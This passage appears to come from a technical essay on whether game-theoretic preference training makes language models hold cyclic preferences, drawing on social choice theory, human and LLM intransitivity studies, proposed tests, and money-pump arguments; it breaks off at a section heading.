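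The mix itself is weak evidence of cyclic preferences in the model. Halpern and colleagues note that when majorities are cyclic, the maximal lottery reflects the unresolved disagreement. But the lottery contains very little information about that disagreement. If every judge reversed every choice, so that B beat A, C beat B and A beat C by the same margins as before, the maximal lottery would still be 2/7 A, 1/7 B and 4/7 C. This follows from Fishburn's result that the balanced lottery is both most and least preferred. Halving every margin wouldn't change it either. Because judges with exactly opposite preferences would lead to the same policy, the policy's answers can't show that it has adopted either set of preferences.

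A KL penalty removes this coincidence. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.5, the original judges produce a policy of about 40 percent A, 28 percent B and 33 percent C, while the reversed judges produce one of about 27, 36 and 37 percent. But a fixed reward with a KL penalty can reproduce either policy exactly, so the answers alone still don't favour the cyclic reading.

The size of the cycle also depends on whom the developers ask. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two groups of users compare three AI models. English speakers rank the models consistently, with model 1 at the top, while Spanish speakers have cyclic preferences, and every margin is 0.6. The pooled preferences form a cycle when fewer than half of the users are English speakers. Above half, model 1 beats both others. It would be strange to say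 that a policy trained on such comparisons gains or loses cyclic preferences of its own when the share of English speakers passes one half.

This reply is a good answer to the claim that training must produce a model with cyclic preferences, but it doesn't show that a model with a scalar goal is any more likely. A single choice from a single menu can't establish either, so if we accept the reply as a reason not to attribute cycles to the model, we shouldn't attribute a scalar goal to it either.

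### An equivalence theorem and its condition

Economists have asked a similar question about people, whose choices also vary from one occasion to the next. Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, prove that a broad class of nontransitive preferences produces exactly the same choice probabilities as a transitive model. In the nontransitive model, each option a has a value v_a, but the strength of preference for it may depend on the values of every other option on the menu. People choose each option in proportion to that strength. In the transitive model, they choose the probabilities p that maximize

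Σ v_a p_a − C(p),

where C is a convex function that acts as a cost of randomizing. Ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty has this form, with rewards as the values and τ KL(p ‖ π_ref) as the cost.

The theorem requires choice probabilities to change continuously with the values and to satisfy cyclic monotonicity. Take any sequence of value settings v¹, v², …, vⁿ and return to v¹ at the end. If p(vⁱ) is the choice distribution under setting i, the condition is

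Σ over i of Σ over a of p_a(vⁱ) (v_aⁱ − v_aⁱ⁺¹) ≥ 0.

When two settings differ only in one option's value, the condition means that raising that value never makes people choose the option less. Longer sequences of settings rule out subtler inconsistencies. The proof uses the fact from convex analysis that choice probabilities meeting the condition are the slopes of some convex function of the values. The cost C can be computed from that function. Fosgerau and Rehbeck conclude that researchers can't distinguish the two models using choices alone and would need other evidence, such as decision times or brain imaging.

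The preference game has no ready-made values, but we can add some. Suppose developers pay a bonus v_y whenever the policy gives response y, whatever the opponent does, and both players receive it. The regularized equilibrium then satisfies

v_y = τ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − P(y ≻ π) + a constant.

Let πⁱ be the equilibrium under the bonuses vⁱ. Substituting this expression into the left side of the monotonicity condition gives

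τ Σ KL(πⁱ ‖ πⁱ⁺¹) + Σ [P(πⁱ ≻ πⁱ⁺¹) − 1/2].

The first sum is never negative. With two settings, the second sum is zero, because one policy's win rate is above one half by the same amount that the other's is below it. So raising one response's bonus never lowers its probability, and a simple experiment with bonuses would show nothing unusual.

With three settings the condition can fail. For example, bonuses can make the policy answer B 80 percent of the time in the first setting, A in the second and C in the third, with the remaining 20 percent split evenly between the other two answers. Each policy then loses to the next, and the last loses to the first, with win rates of 27, 48 and 41 percent. These win rates total 0.343 less than 1.5, and the KL divergences total 4.37. At τ = 0.05 the expression is about −0.12, which violates the condition. With a larger τ, a violation requires more settings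 with smaller changes between them, so that the KL terms shrink toward zero while the shortfall in win rates doesn't. If the margins were pure differences in scores, the second sum would cancel around any loop and the condition would always hold.

So the equivalence fails in the preference game whenever the margins have a leftover cycle. No single penalty on randomizing can make all the equilibria match the choices of an agent that maximizes these bonuses. Standard RLHF with a frozen reward satisfies the condition, because the bonuses add to the reward. For one finished policy under one set of bonuses, though, the condition rules nothing out, and a transitive description is always available. The theorem therefore supports the reply about a single policy, but not the broader claim that game-theoretic training is equivalent to maximizing a score.

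A response can also become "better" if the judges like it more. In the running example, suppose C's win rate against A rises from 60 to 70 percent and nothing else changes. The maximal lottery becomes 1/4 A, 1/4 B and 1/2 C, so C's share falls from 57 to 50 percent. This happens because A becomes less useful, so the lottery gives more weight to B, which usually beats C.

*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) proves that NLHF with a KL penalty can lower a response's probability when the response rises in a judge's ranking. If every judge ranks all the responses, this can happen if and only if τ, the strength of the penalty, is below 1/8. If judges may give incomplete or inconsistent comparisons, the threshold is 3/8. Munos and colleagues used a τ of 0.008 in their summarization experiment, far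 below both thresholds. Under DPO, a response never loses probability this way, whatever the strength of the penalty.

### Tests that could separate the readings

A trained model might pursue a fixed score, have a stock of habits that reproduce the trained mix, or have cyclic preferences of its own. A direct test would be to offer the finished model a restricted menu in the prompt, without retraining it. The table gives the predictions for a model trained to the maximal lottery, if the Borda scores from the decomposition serve as the fixed score and habits keep their relative strengths.

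| Menu | Fixed score | Habits | Cyclic preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A | A 67%, B 33% | A |
| {B, C} | C | B 20%, C 80% | B |
| {C, A} | A | A 33%, C 67% | C |

The middle menu, B or C, is the most useful because only a model with cyclic preferences would favour B. B is the response the model gives least often when every response is available, so habit alone would lead it to choose C. In the other two menus, habit and cyclic preferences would lead to the same response, so a researcher would have to distinguish a tendency from a firm choice.

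The test should use kinds of request that training did not cover. A request to choose between two answers is itself a prompt, and if similar requests appeared in training, the objective would have taught the model the majority winner for each one separately. Researchers should also vary the wording and the order of the options, since a model that tends to pick the first option can appear to have a cycle. To rule out indifference, they should check that the model still picks its favoured answer when that answer is given a small disadvantage, such as a minor flaw.

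The second test asks the model to judge which of two finished responses is better, many times for each pair. The results can then be split into scores and a leftover cycle, as in the first test. A model that has adopted cyclic preferences might also judge mixes as SSB utility predicts, for instance by preferring A to B but reversing when both are mixed with enough C. The main difficulty is that a model can report what people prefer without sharing the preference. Comparing its judgments with those of the starting model would show what training changed. Asking it separately which answer it would give and which answer most people would like might show whether the two differ.

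Removing B and retraining, as in the earlier menu test, checks the training process rather than the finished model. Developers could also check the process by taking the policy through a sequence of bonuses that ends where it started, or by raising one response in the judges' rankings and seeing whether its probability falls.

Another such test is whether the order of training stages changes the result. Holliday and colleagues show that DPO multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends only on the judges' comparisons, so two stages with different judges give the same result in either order. In the preference game, the factor also depends on the resulting policy, and the order can matter a great deal. They take real rankings of four responses to one prompt, split the judges into two groups, and calculate the equilibria from a real model's starting probabilities with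 τ = 0.01. Nearly all the probability ends up on one response in one order and on a different response in the other. Order can't have this effect if the margins are pure score differences, but a leftover cycle is enough to allow it, even without a preference cycle.

Retraining tests also assume that training gets close to the equilibrium. When Holliday and colleagues trained models with Nash-MD, most results were close to the predictions, but in some runs the predicted winner had almost no probability at the start, and training favoured a response the model was already more likely to give. A researcher who saw only the final answers could mistake this result for a stable preference. To avoid this, an experiment should start from a model that gives every response in the test a reasonable chance.

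## How often are real preferences cyclic, and do trained models inherit the cycles?

If one response beats every other (a Condorcet winner), the unregularized game-theoretic policy always gives that response. We then predict the same answer whether we describe the policy as maximizing a fixed score or as having adopted the judges' preferences. The predictions differ only on prompts with no Condorcet winner, so it matters how common those prompts are.

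A preference cycle doesn't always rule out a winner. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give an example with four responses. Three of them beat one another in a cycle, with win rates of 51 to 54 percent, and the fourth beats all three, with win rates of 51 to 53 percent. The policy always gives the fourth, so the cycle would matter only if that response were unavailable. Liu and colleagues prove that if no two responses tie and no response beats all the others, there must be a cycle. They also prove that scores can put every pair in the majority's order if and only if there are no cycles. Cycles among the best responses therefore change what the policy writes, while cycles lower down only prevent scores from matching the majority's preferences.

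### Cycles within one person

A group of judges can produce a cycle even if each judge has a consistent ranking, as Ana, Bob and Carla do. A single person's choices can also be cyclic. For *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students chose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, and nobody chose the reverse cycle. Anyone who always picks the partner who is better on two of the three qualities will make the same choices as those 17 students.

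Ordinary noise can't easily explain why all 17 cycles ran in the same direction. Suppose each student had private scores for the partners and chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with independent errors. Under that formula the odds around any loop multiply to 1, so a cycle is exactly as likely as its reverse. The chance that all 17 cycles would run the same way is then 1 in 65,536.

A student whose ranking shifted from one question to the next could still produce this pattern. If a student drew one of Ana's, Bob's and Carla's rankings at random for each question, one cycle would be eight times as likely as its reverse. As with groups, such a student's three win probabilities could not add up to more than 2. In May's data, 39 students preferred X to Y, 57 preferred Y to Z, and 33 preferred Z to X, for a total of 2.08. This exceeds the limit by less than one standard error, so the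 data don't rule out shifting rankings.

These majorities also make the group's preferences cyclic, and the maximal lottery would choose X 72 percent of the time, Z 22 percent and Y 6 percent. The group's cycle here depends on the 17 students whose own preferences are cyclic. Without them, Y would beat X by 23 votes to 22 and Z by 40 to 5, making it the Condorcet winner.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky looked for cycles that persist when people face the same choices many times. Across his five gambles, the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He expected people to overlook the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to prefer the better chance when the gambles were far apart. He picked eight of 18 students because they had shown signs of this pattern, and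 each compared every pair 20 times. Most of the eight chose roughly as he predicted. Because he selected them for it, we can't infer from his experiment how common such cycles are.

Later researchers questioned whether the cycles were real. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data with a more appropriate statistical test and found a significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight students. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reconsidered his data and more than 20 other studies. They found that much of the evidence fits people whose ranking is consistent at any given moment but can change from one moment to another.

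For the game-theoretic objective, the source of a cycle makes no difference, because the maximal lottery depends only on the win probabilities.

### How likely is a winner among many responses?

Liu and colleagues estimate how often aggregation alone produces cycles, assuming that every judge has a strict ranking. Three responses can be ranked in six ways. If every division of the population among these rankings is equally likely, about 6 percent of divisions produce a cycle.

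The figure is much higher when there are many responses. Suppose three judges each rank n responses at random, an assumption social choice theorists call impartial culture. For large n, the chance that one response beats all the others is about 2.8/√n, which is 2.8 percent for 10,000 responses and 0.28 percent for a million.

Liu and colleagues extend this result to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight. A judge picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from those that remain, and so on down the ranking. If the weights stay within fixed bounds and there are m judges, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks in proportion to

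n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. The exponent is −1/2 for three judges and −2/3 for five, and it approaches −1 as the number of judges grows. The chance of a winner still goes to zero if fewer than half of the judges rank the responses in any way they like, as long as they do so independently of the rest.

These results depend heavily on the bounds. If the best response has at most 1,000 times the weight of the worst, a judge choosing among a million responses will rank the best one first at most about 0.1 percent of the time. That may be realistic for thousands of paraphrases of a good answer, where judges have little reason to agree on a favourite, but a cycle among paraphrases matters little in practice. It would be more worrying if a model recommended surgery over medication, medication over waiting, and waiting over surgery, and the Luce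 model doesn't show how likely that is.

The size of the panel matters even more. Under the Luce model, the chance that a randomly drawn judge ranks y above y' is y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. With enough judges, the majority favours the higher-weighted response in every pair, so there are no cycles. The cycles in the theorem appear because the number of responses grows while the panel stays the same size. A preference model that learned the whole population's win probabilities would have a Condorcet winner, unless two responses tied for the highest weight. Cycles in a large population require more structured disagreement, as among Ana, Bob and Carla.

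Limited data can also create a cycle that doesn't exist in the population. Suppose A beats B 90 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent, and A beats C 51 percent, so A is the Condorcet winner. In a sample of 1,000 judgments on A and C, C has about a 26 percent chance of coming out ahead. If a preference model learned the wrong majority from such a sample, the maximal lottery would make the jump described earlier in reverse, from always giving A to mostly giving C.

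### Comparison data and model judges

Real comparisons between whole AI models show little sign of cycles at the top. Khalaf and colleagues analysed votes from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. On the pooled votes, the maximal lottery put all its weight on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The summarization experiment also found no clear cycles among policies. But both results are averages over many prompts, so there could still be cycles on individual prompts.

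Developers often use language models as judges because human comparisons are expensive. These judges can be inconsistent in ways that people are not. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items. The models picked the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, or which person to sacrifice to a runaway car. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four prompt wordings, with the options labelled by random letters.

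Chawla and colleagues measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C is at least the higher of the other two win rates. They calculated the average shortfall and subtracted the shortfall that a single noisy ranking would produce. The excess was positive for every model on every task, even with the wording and order held fixed, so a bias toward the first or second option can't fully explain it. The excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

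A judge can violate the condition without having a cycle, so these figures are not cycle rates. Suppose a judge's scores for three answers average 2, 1 and 0, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first two answers and 3 for the third. The first answer beats the second 92 percent of the time, the second beats the third 63 percent, and the first beats the third 74 percent. There is no cycle, but 74 is well below the 92 that the condition requires. The test by Chawla and colleagues rules out a single ranking with the same noise for every item, but not one whose noise varies between items.

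Some of the models' choices did form cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Other inconsistencies were plainly mistakes. Cities have a true order by population, yet DeepSeek-R1 14B violated the condition on 5.7 percent of city triplets, and on 13.8 percent of those that included Denver.

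Such inconsistencies can affect published rankings. Chawla and colleagues cite work by Yi Xu and others showing that when a model judge has nontransitive preferences, a leaderboard can depend on the baseline it compares every model with. Asking for numbers instead of choices doesn't remove the inconsistencies. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to judge a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, and found large, persistent departures from any single utility function. A policy trained on such judgments could mix its answers because of a judge's errors, even if the people it was meant to serve agreed on a winner.

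### Training on a known cycle

In an experiment, researchers can choose the cycle and see what training does with it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues did this in the colour experiments described earlier, where they also tried game-theoretic training on the five voters with a majority for blue:

| Voters | Condorcet winner | RLHF | Game-theoretic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Blue | Red | Blue |
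| The same five, without green | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Ana, Bob and Carla | None | Green | Each about a third |

The first two rows are good evidence that game-theoretic training can find a majority winner that RLHF misses. The third row is weaker evidence that it finds the maximal lottery in a cycle. To help the model explore, Maura-Rivero and colleagues increased a bonus for varied output in the game-theoretic runs and sampled a tenth of each batch evenly from the three colours. Both choices favour an even mix, which is also the maximal lottery for Ana, Bob and Carla. The bonus didn't stop the model from choosing blue in the first two cases. But in a symmetric cycle the three colours have nearly equal rewards when the mix is nearly even, so a weak push could have a larger effect. A lopsided cycle would be a better test, because the maximal lottery for A, B and C in the running example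 is far from even.

The two methods also differed in that the game-theoretic runs lasted 30 epochs and took win rates directly from the voters' choices, while the RLHF runs lasted four epochs and used a learned reward model. The researchers tested each trained model only on its training prompt. They didn't offer a model trained on all three colours a choice between just two, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either model had acquired the voters' cycle.

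### Do language models' own preferences run in cycles?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) is the main study of cycles in language models' own stated preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders and allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then calculated the probability of a cycle in random sets of three outcomes. This probability fell sharply as models became more capable, to less than 1 percent for the largest, compared with 25 percent for random choices.

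The low rate is strong evidence that the larger models had a broadly consistent ranking, but much weaker evidence about close choices, because most random sets of three contain outcomes of very different value. Suppose a model sorted the 500 outcomes into five groups of 100, always preferred the better group, and chose at random within a group. Only sets drawn entirely from one group could form a cycle, so the overall rate would be just under 1 percent, even though the model had no stable preferences within any group. A model with systematically cyclic preferences within groups would also pass the test if the cycles were rare enough. The game-theoretic objective is most likely to produce cycles among close competitors, and few random sets consist entirely of these.

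A low cycle rate also doesn't establish a scalar goal in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense, because preferences can be transitive and still violate Independence. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by including lotteries among the options. The fitted utility of a lottery came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes as models became more capable. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is some evidence that a utility function predicts choices in other settings, though it leaves many choices unexplained.

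The forced choice may also make preferences look more complete than they are. A model that regards two outcomes as incomparable still has to answer "A" or "B". If it always picks the first option, averaging over the two orders makes it look indifferent between the outcomes, which is different from finding them incomparable. Mazeika and colleagues treat more confident choices as a sign of completeness, but that confidence doesn't show how a model would answer if it could decline to choose.

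### Replications and criticisms

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. Utilities fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94.4 percent of its remaining choices on average, and the models passed the transitivity checks.

The next experiment tested whether these preferences worked as goals. The models were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition, and then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated text. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome compared the results. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2 percent of the time (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6 percent). Urging the model to do well raised the win rate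 to 76.8 percent, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognize it. Consistent stated preferences are therefore not enough to show that a model will work toward what it says it prefers.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenge the claim that models have consistent preferences. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and gave each one three better and three worse versions. They compared all seven versions with 30 fixed statements, which produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how an outcome's win rate against one statement changed as the outcome improved. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose an outcome as the outcome improves. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 percent of curves met this standard, with a range from 10.1 to 80.1 percent. But when the models compared two versions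 of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time.

Together these results allow for cycles. A model might prefer an outcome to some statement, prefer an improved version of the outcome to the original, and yet prefer the statement to the improved version. But the failure rate of about 40 percent doesn't measure how often cycles occur. A fall in the win rate from 90 to 85 percent counts as a failure, although the model usually prefers the outcome in both cases. Each curve also has six steps, and a fall at any one of them makes the whole curve fail. If the steps were independent, a 92 percent chance of passing each one would produce the observed average failure rate.

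The measure can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 percent, but its choices showed a significant trend on only 58 percent of curves. Ajayi and colleagues note that its average win rates stayed remarkably flat as outcomes improved. Some of its apparent coherence may therefore come from responding little to the improvements.

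Ajayi and colleagues found no clear increase in coherence with scale. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 percent, below the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini at 54.1 percent. Reasoning before a choice often makes a model's choices more coherent, but not always. It raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

The pretrained-only version of GLM-4.5 scored 10.1 percent, far below the fine-tuned version, but the low score may mostly reflect how it was measured. Ajayi and colleagues calculated this model's win rates from the probabilities it gave to each answer, whereas they counted the other models' actual choices. Probabilities can register tiny falls that counted choices would miss. Despite its low score, the pretrained model's curves were closer to a steady rise than the average model's.

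### One model, several rankings

Chawla and colleagues offer another explanation for inconsistent choices. They suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and use different ones on different occasions, much as Regenwetter and colleagues proposed for people. To test this, they fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry rankings, each with some probability of choosing at random, and used it to predict choices on pairs left out of the fit. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and isotopes.

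In the human data on the car dilemmas, the largest component is a preference for protecting children and pregnant women, and it accounts for 59 percent of comparisons. Another component, a preference for protecting doctors and executives, accounts for 26 percent. Gemma 4 31B has only one component, which resembles the largest human one, while most of the other models have several.

A mixture of rankings can't explain every excess. OLMo 3 7B had one of the larger excesses on the isotope task, 7.7 percentage points, but the fit found only one ranking. Gemma 4 31B also had a significant excess on the car dilemmas, again with only one ranking. Noise that varies between items is one possible reason. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate multiple rankings from errors correlated across comparisons.

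A mixture of rankings also couldn't reproduce the three win probabilities in the running example, because they add up to more than 2.

If the mixture account is right, a model could have cyclic preferences without any game-theoretic training. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a pretrained model to a voting rule that picks one person at random and adopts that person's first choice. A model that imitated a different author each time it compared two options could reproduce the cycle among Ana, Bob and Carla, even if every author was consistent. Finding a cycle after game-theoretic training would therefore not by itself show that the training caused it.

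### Comparing the two kinds of training

None of these studies measures cycle rates in models that differ only in whether their training objective was reward-based or game-theoretic. *Utility Engineering* found low rates but didn't separate models by training method, so its results can't show whether game-theoretic training passes the judges' cycles on to models.

A controlled comparison would use three copies of one pretrained model. Researchers would train one copy with a frozen reward model and another with a game-theoretic objective, using the same judges, KL penalty and amount of training. They would keep the third without further training to measure the cycles already present. The judges' preferences should contain lopsided cycles on some topics and consistent rankings on others. After training, the researchers would run the restricted-menu test described earlier on new questions related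 to the training topics.

Researchers testing whether models inherit cycles should choose sets of three options with similar values instead of random sets, and record the direction of each cycle. Under Bradley–Terry noise, cycles run equally often in both directions, so an excess of cycles in the same direction as the judges' would be much better evidence of inheritance than a high overall rate. To distinguish a cycle rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent with 80 percent power, they would need about 2,300 independent sets for each model, and more if the sets shared options. They would also need several training runs with each objective to separate its effect from chance differences between runs.

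If only the game-theoretic copy reproduced the judges' cycles on new questions, that would be evidence that game-theoretic training passes on cyclic preferences. If both trained copies did, the comparison data would be a more likely cause than the objective. If neither did, the cycles would probably be a feature of the training game that had not carried over into the model's preferences.

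## Can such an agent be exploited, and would reflection give it a single utility function?

Suppose a trained model has the cyclic preferences that those tests look for. The usual argument against such preferences is that someone could exploit them to take the agent's money repeatedly. If the argument is sound, an agent that can examine and change its own preferences may have a reason to replace the cycle with a single utility function.

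### The money pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells a story from 1955 about a professor with a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. The professor prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. The professor would rather have an associate professorship at $5,500 than the assistant one, because it carries more prestige for slightly less pay, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes the professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

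The running example contains the same kind of cycle. A beats B 90 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent and C beats A 60 percent, so an agent that holds A would trade it for C, then C for B, then B for A. The fee for each trade can be a small flaw in the response instead of money. Suppose each flaw lowers the response's chance of winning any comparison by one percentage point, and write A⁻ for A with one flaw. A⁻ beats B 89 percent of the time, so an agent holding B will trade it for A⁻, even though the agent started with A and could have kept it.

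An agent that knows all the offers in advance can avoid this trap. It can see that it would accept the last trade, from B to A⁻, so trading C for B would leave it with A⁻. It prefers C to A⁻, so it trades A for C, stops there and pays nothing. Decision theorists call this reasoning, from the last choice back to the first, backward induction.

Foresight doesn't help against a different series of offers, which Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump. The agent again starts with A:

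1. The exploiter offers A⁻ in exchange for A. If the agent accepts, the offers end.
2. If it declines, the exploiter offers B for A. If the agent accepts, the offers end.
3. If it declines again, the exploiter offers C for A.

At the third offer, the agent would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A⁻ and B, so the agent takes A⁻. It has paid for A, which it could have kept for free by declining all three offers. Taking A⁻ was sensible given what the agent would have done later, so Gustafsson blames the preferences.

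His conclusion is about rationality, not about how much a cyclic agent is likely to lose. He thinks an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on which situations it happens to face, so it doesn't matter whether the agent will ever meet such an exploiter.

Some critics reply that money-pump arguments would count against even a preference for more money over less. Suppose an exploiter makes an endless series of offers, each of which adds to the agent's money. If the agent accepts every one, the exploiter takes all the money back and charges a fee. An agent that prefers more money to less seems bound to lose. Gustafsson answers that an agent with foresight can't be required to accept every offer. If it expected to accept all the later ones, it could see that accepting the first would lead to a loss.

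### The reply from mixtures

Fishburn agreed that it is irrational to be a money pump, but doubted that any sensible person who understood the game would play it. He also pointed out that the agent can choose a mixture instead. Brandl and Brandt develop this reply by noting that the exploiter in the standard pump offers only pairs of outcomes, so the agent can never choose from all the mixtures at once. If it could, it would pick the maximal lottery and have no reason to exchange it later.

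The role of money in the pump is also disputed. Fishburn (1991), in *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory*, objected that the pump applies "transitive thinking" to an intransitive world, a remark Brandl and Brandt quote. This objection is weak on its own, because an agent can have cyclic preferences among A, B and C and still prefer every response without a flaw to the same response with one, which is all the pump requires.

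In the running example, the maximal lottery (2/7 A, 1/7 B and 4/7 C) ties with every other mix of the three. An agent holding it would therefore refuse to exchange it for another mix if there were any fee, because an alternative with one flaw wins only 49 percent of the time.

However, Fishburn describes the best mixture as maximally preferred "ex ante", meaning before the agent draws a response from it. After the draw, the agent has a single response, and in a cycle some other response beats it.

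### After the draw

Suppose an exploiter waits for the draw and then offers whichever response beats the result:

| Response drawn | Probability | Offered instead | Chance that the new response beats the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/7 | C | 0.6 |
| B | 1/7 | A | 0.9 |
| C | 4/7 | B | 0.7 |

The agent prefers the new response in every row. Consider the plan of always swapping. If we compare each new response with the one it replaces, the plan wins

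(2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.7)/7 = 4.9/7 = 70 percent of the time.

We can also treat the plan as a lottery. It gives C when the draw was A, A when it was B, and B when it was C, so its probabilities are 1/7 for A, 4/7 for B and 2/7 for C. Every mix of the three ties with the maximal lottery, so if we draw one response from the plan's lottery and a separate one from the original, each wins half the time. If each swap adds one flaw, the plan wins 69 percent of the time when we compare each replacement with the response it replaced, but only 49 percent when we draw the two independently.

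The two figures differ because the first depends on which new response goes with which old one. In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), Bar-Hillel and Margalit give an example with three gambles, whose payoffs depend on which of three equally likely states occurs:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| B | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| C | $200 | $300 | $100 |

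Each gamble offers the same prizes with the same probabilities, so if we draw their results separately, any two are equally likely to beat each other. But if the same state determines all three results, A pays more than B in two of the three states, B pays more than C in two, and C pays more than A in two. Someone who would rather be $100 ahead in two states than $200 ahead in one could therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

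In the game-theoretic objective, the two policies write their responses separately, so the draws are independent. A policy that always swapped would score no higher against the maximal lottery than the lottery scores against itself, and it would score lower if swapping carried a penalty. The objective therefore doesn't reward a model for learning to swap.

A different training set-up could teach it. Suppose developers had a model revise its drafts and rewarded it whenever a judge preferred the revision to the draft, so that the comparison was made draw by draw. If the first drafts came from the maximal lottery, the judge would prefer the revision 70 percent of the time in the first round of swaps, 80 percent in the second and 70 percent in the third, which would bring back the original draft.

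The offer of a swap also separates three kinds of agent that are hard to tell apart before the draw:

| Agent | Free swap | Swap that adds one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes its score against the maximal lottery | Indifferent | Declines |
| Acts on its pairwise preferences | Accepts | Accepts |
| Resolutely keeps to the lottery it chose | Declines | Declines |

The first agent gives each response a score of 1/2, so it gains nothing by swapping. The second compares the response it has with the one on offer, and would accept a loss of up to 10 percentage points to replace A with C, 40 to replace B with A, and 20 to replace C with B. The third also prefers the new response, but sticks to its plan of keeping the old one. An experimenter could tell the first agent from the third by offering only A and B at the start. The first wouldn't care which it got, while the third would choose A.

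### Three ways to plan

The independent-draw reading determines how the agent should rank lotteries before the draw, but the agent is still tempted to swap A for C afterwards. Once it holds A for certain and can have C for certain, it prefers C under both ways of comparing them. Whether it keeps to the lottery therefore depends on how it makes a series of choices.

LaValle and Fishburn (1988), in *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences*, compare three procedures for choosing in two stages, where the agent first picks a group of options and then picks from that group. A holistic agent chooses once from all the options, while naive and sophisticated agents choose stage by stage. As these terms are usually used, a naive agent starts on the plan that now looks best without asking whether it will carry the plan out, and a sophisticated agent predicts its later choices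 and takes them as given.

Suppose the agent must first choose between taking B and keeping both A and C available. If it doesn't take B, it then chooses between A and C.

| Procedure | Result | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | A 2/7, B 1/7, C 4/7 | None |
| Naive | B 1/7, C 6/7 | B, which wins 67% |
| Sophisticated | B | A, which wins 90% |

The naive agent takes B one time in seven, as the maximal lottery requires. When it passes up B, it plans to take A a third of the time, but once only A and C remain, it always takes C. The sophisticated agent knows it would take C at the second stage, so it compares B with C and takes B. If A beat C instead, A would beat both other options, and all three procedures would choose A.

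LaValle and Fishburn find that the three procedures can give radically different results when preferences are intransitive but always agree when they are transitive. They defend cyclic preferences but grant that this result can count as an argument for transitivity. The argument supports a ranking but not a full scalar goal. The procedures agree even if the agent's transitive preferences violate Independence, so the agent need not be maximizing the expected value of any score. Gustafsson defends Independence with a separate money pump, which assumes that the agent already has complete and transitive preferences.

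The Upfront Money Pump ends with the two-stage choice in the table. A sophisticated agent expects to finish with B, so it pays for A⁻ at the start. Mixing protects the agent only if it carries out the whole plan, and recalculating the maximal lottery at every step does not protect it. In the original pump with three trades, an agent that recalculated would keep A two times in seven and otherwise trade it for C. It would then face another cycle, among C, B and A⁻, and would stop at C about 56 percent of the time. Otherwise it would go on to B and then, with only B and A⁻ left, take A⁻. Overall, it would pay for A about 32 percent of the time.

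### Paying for protection from oneself

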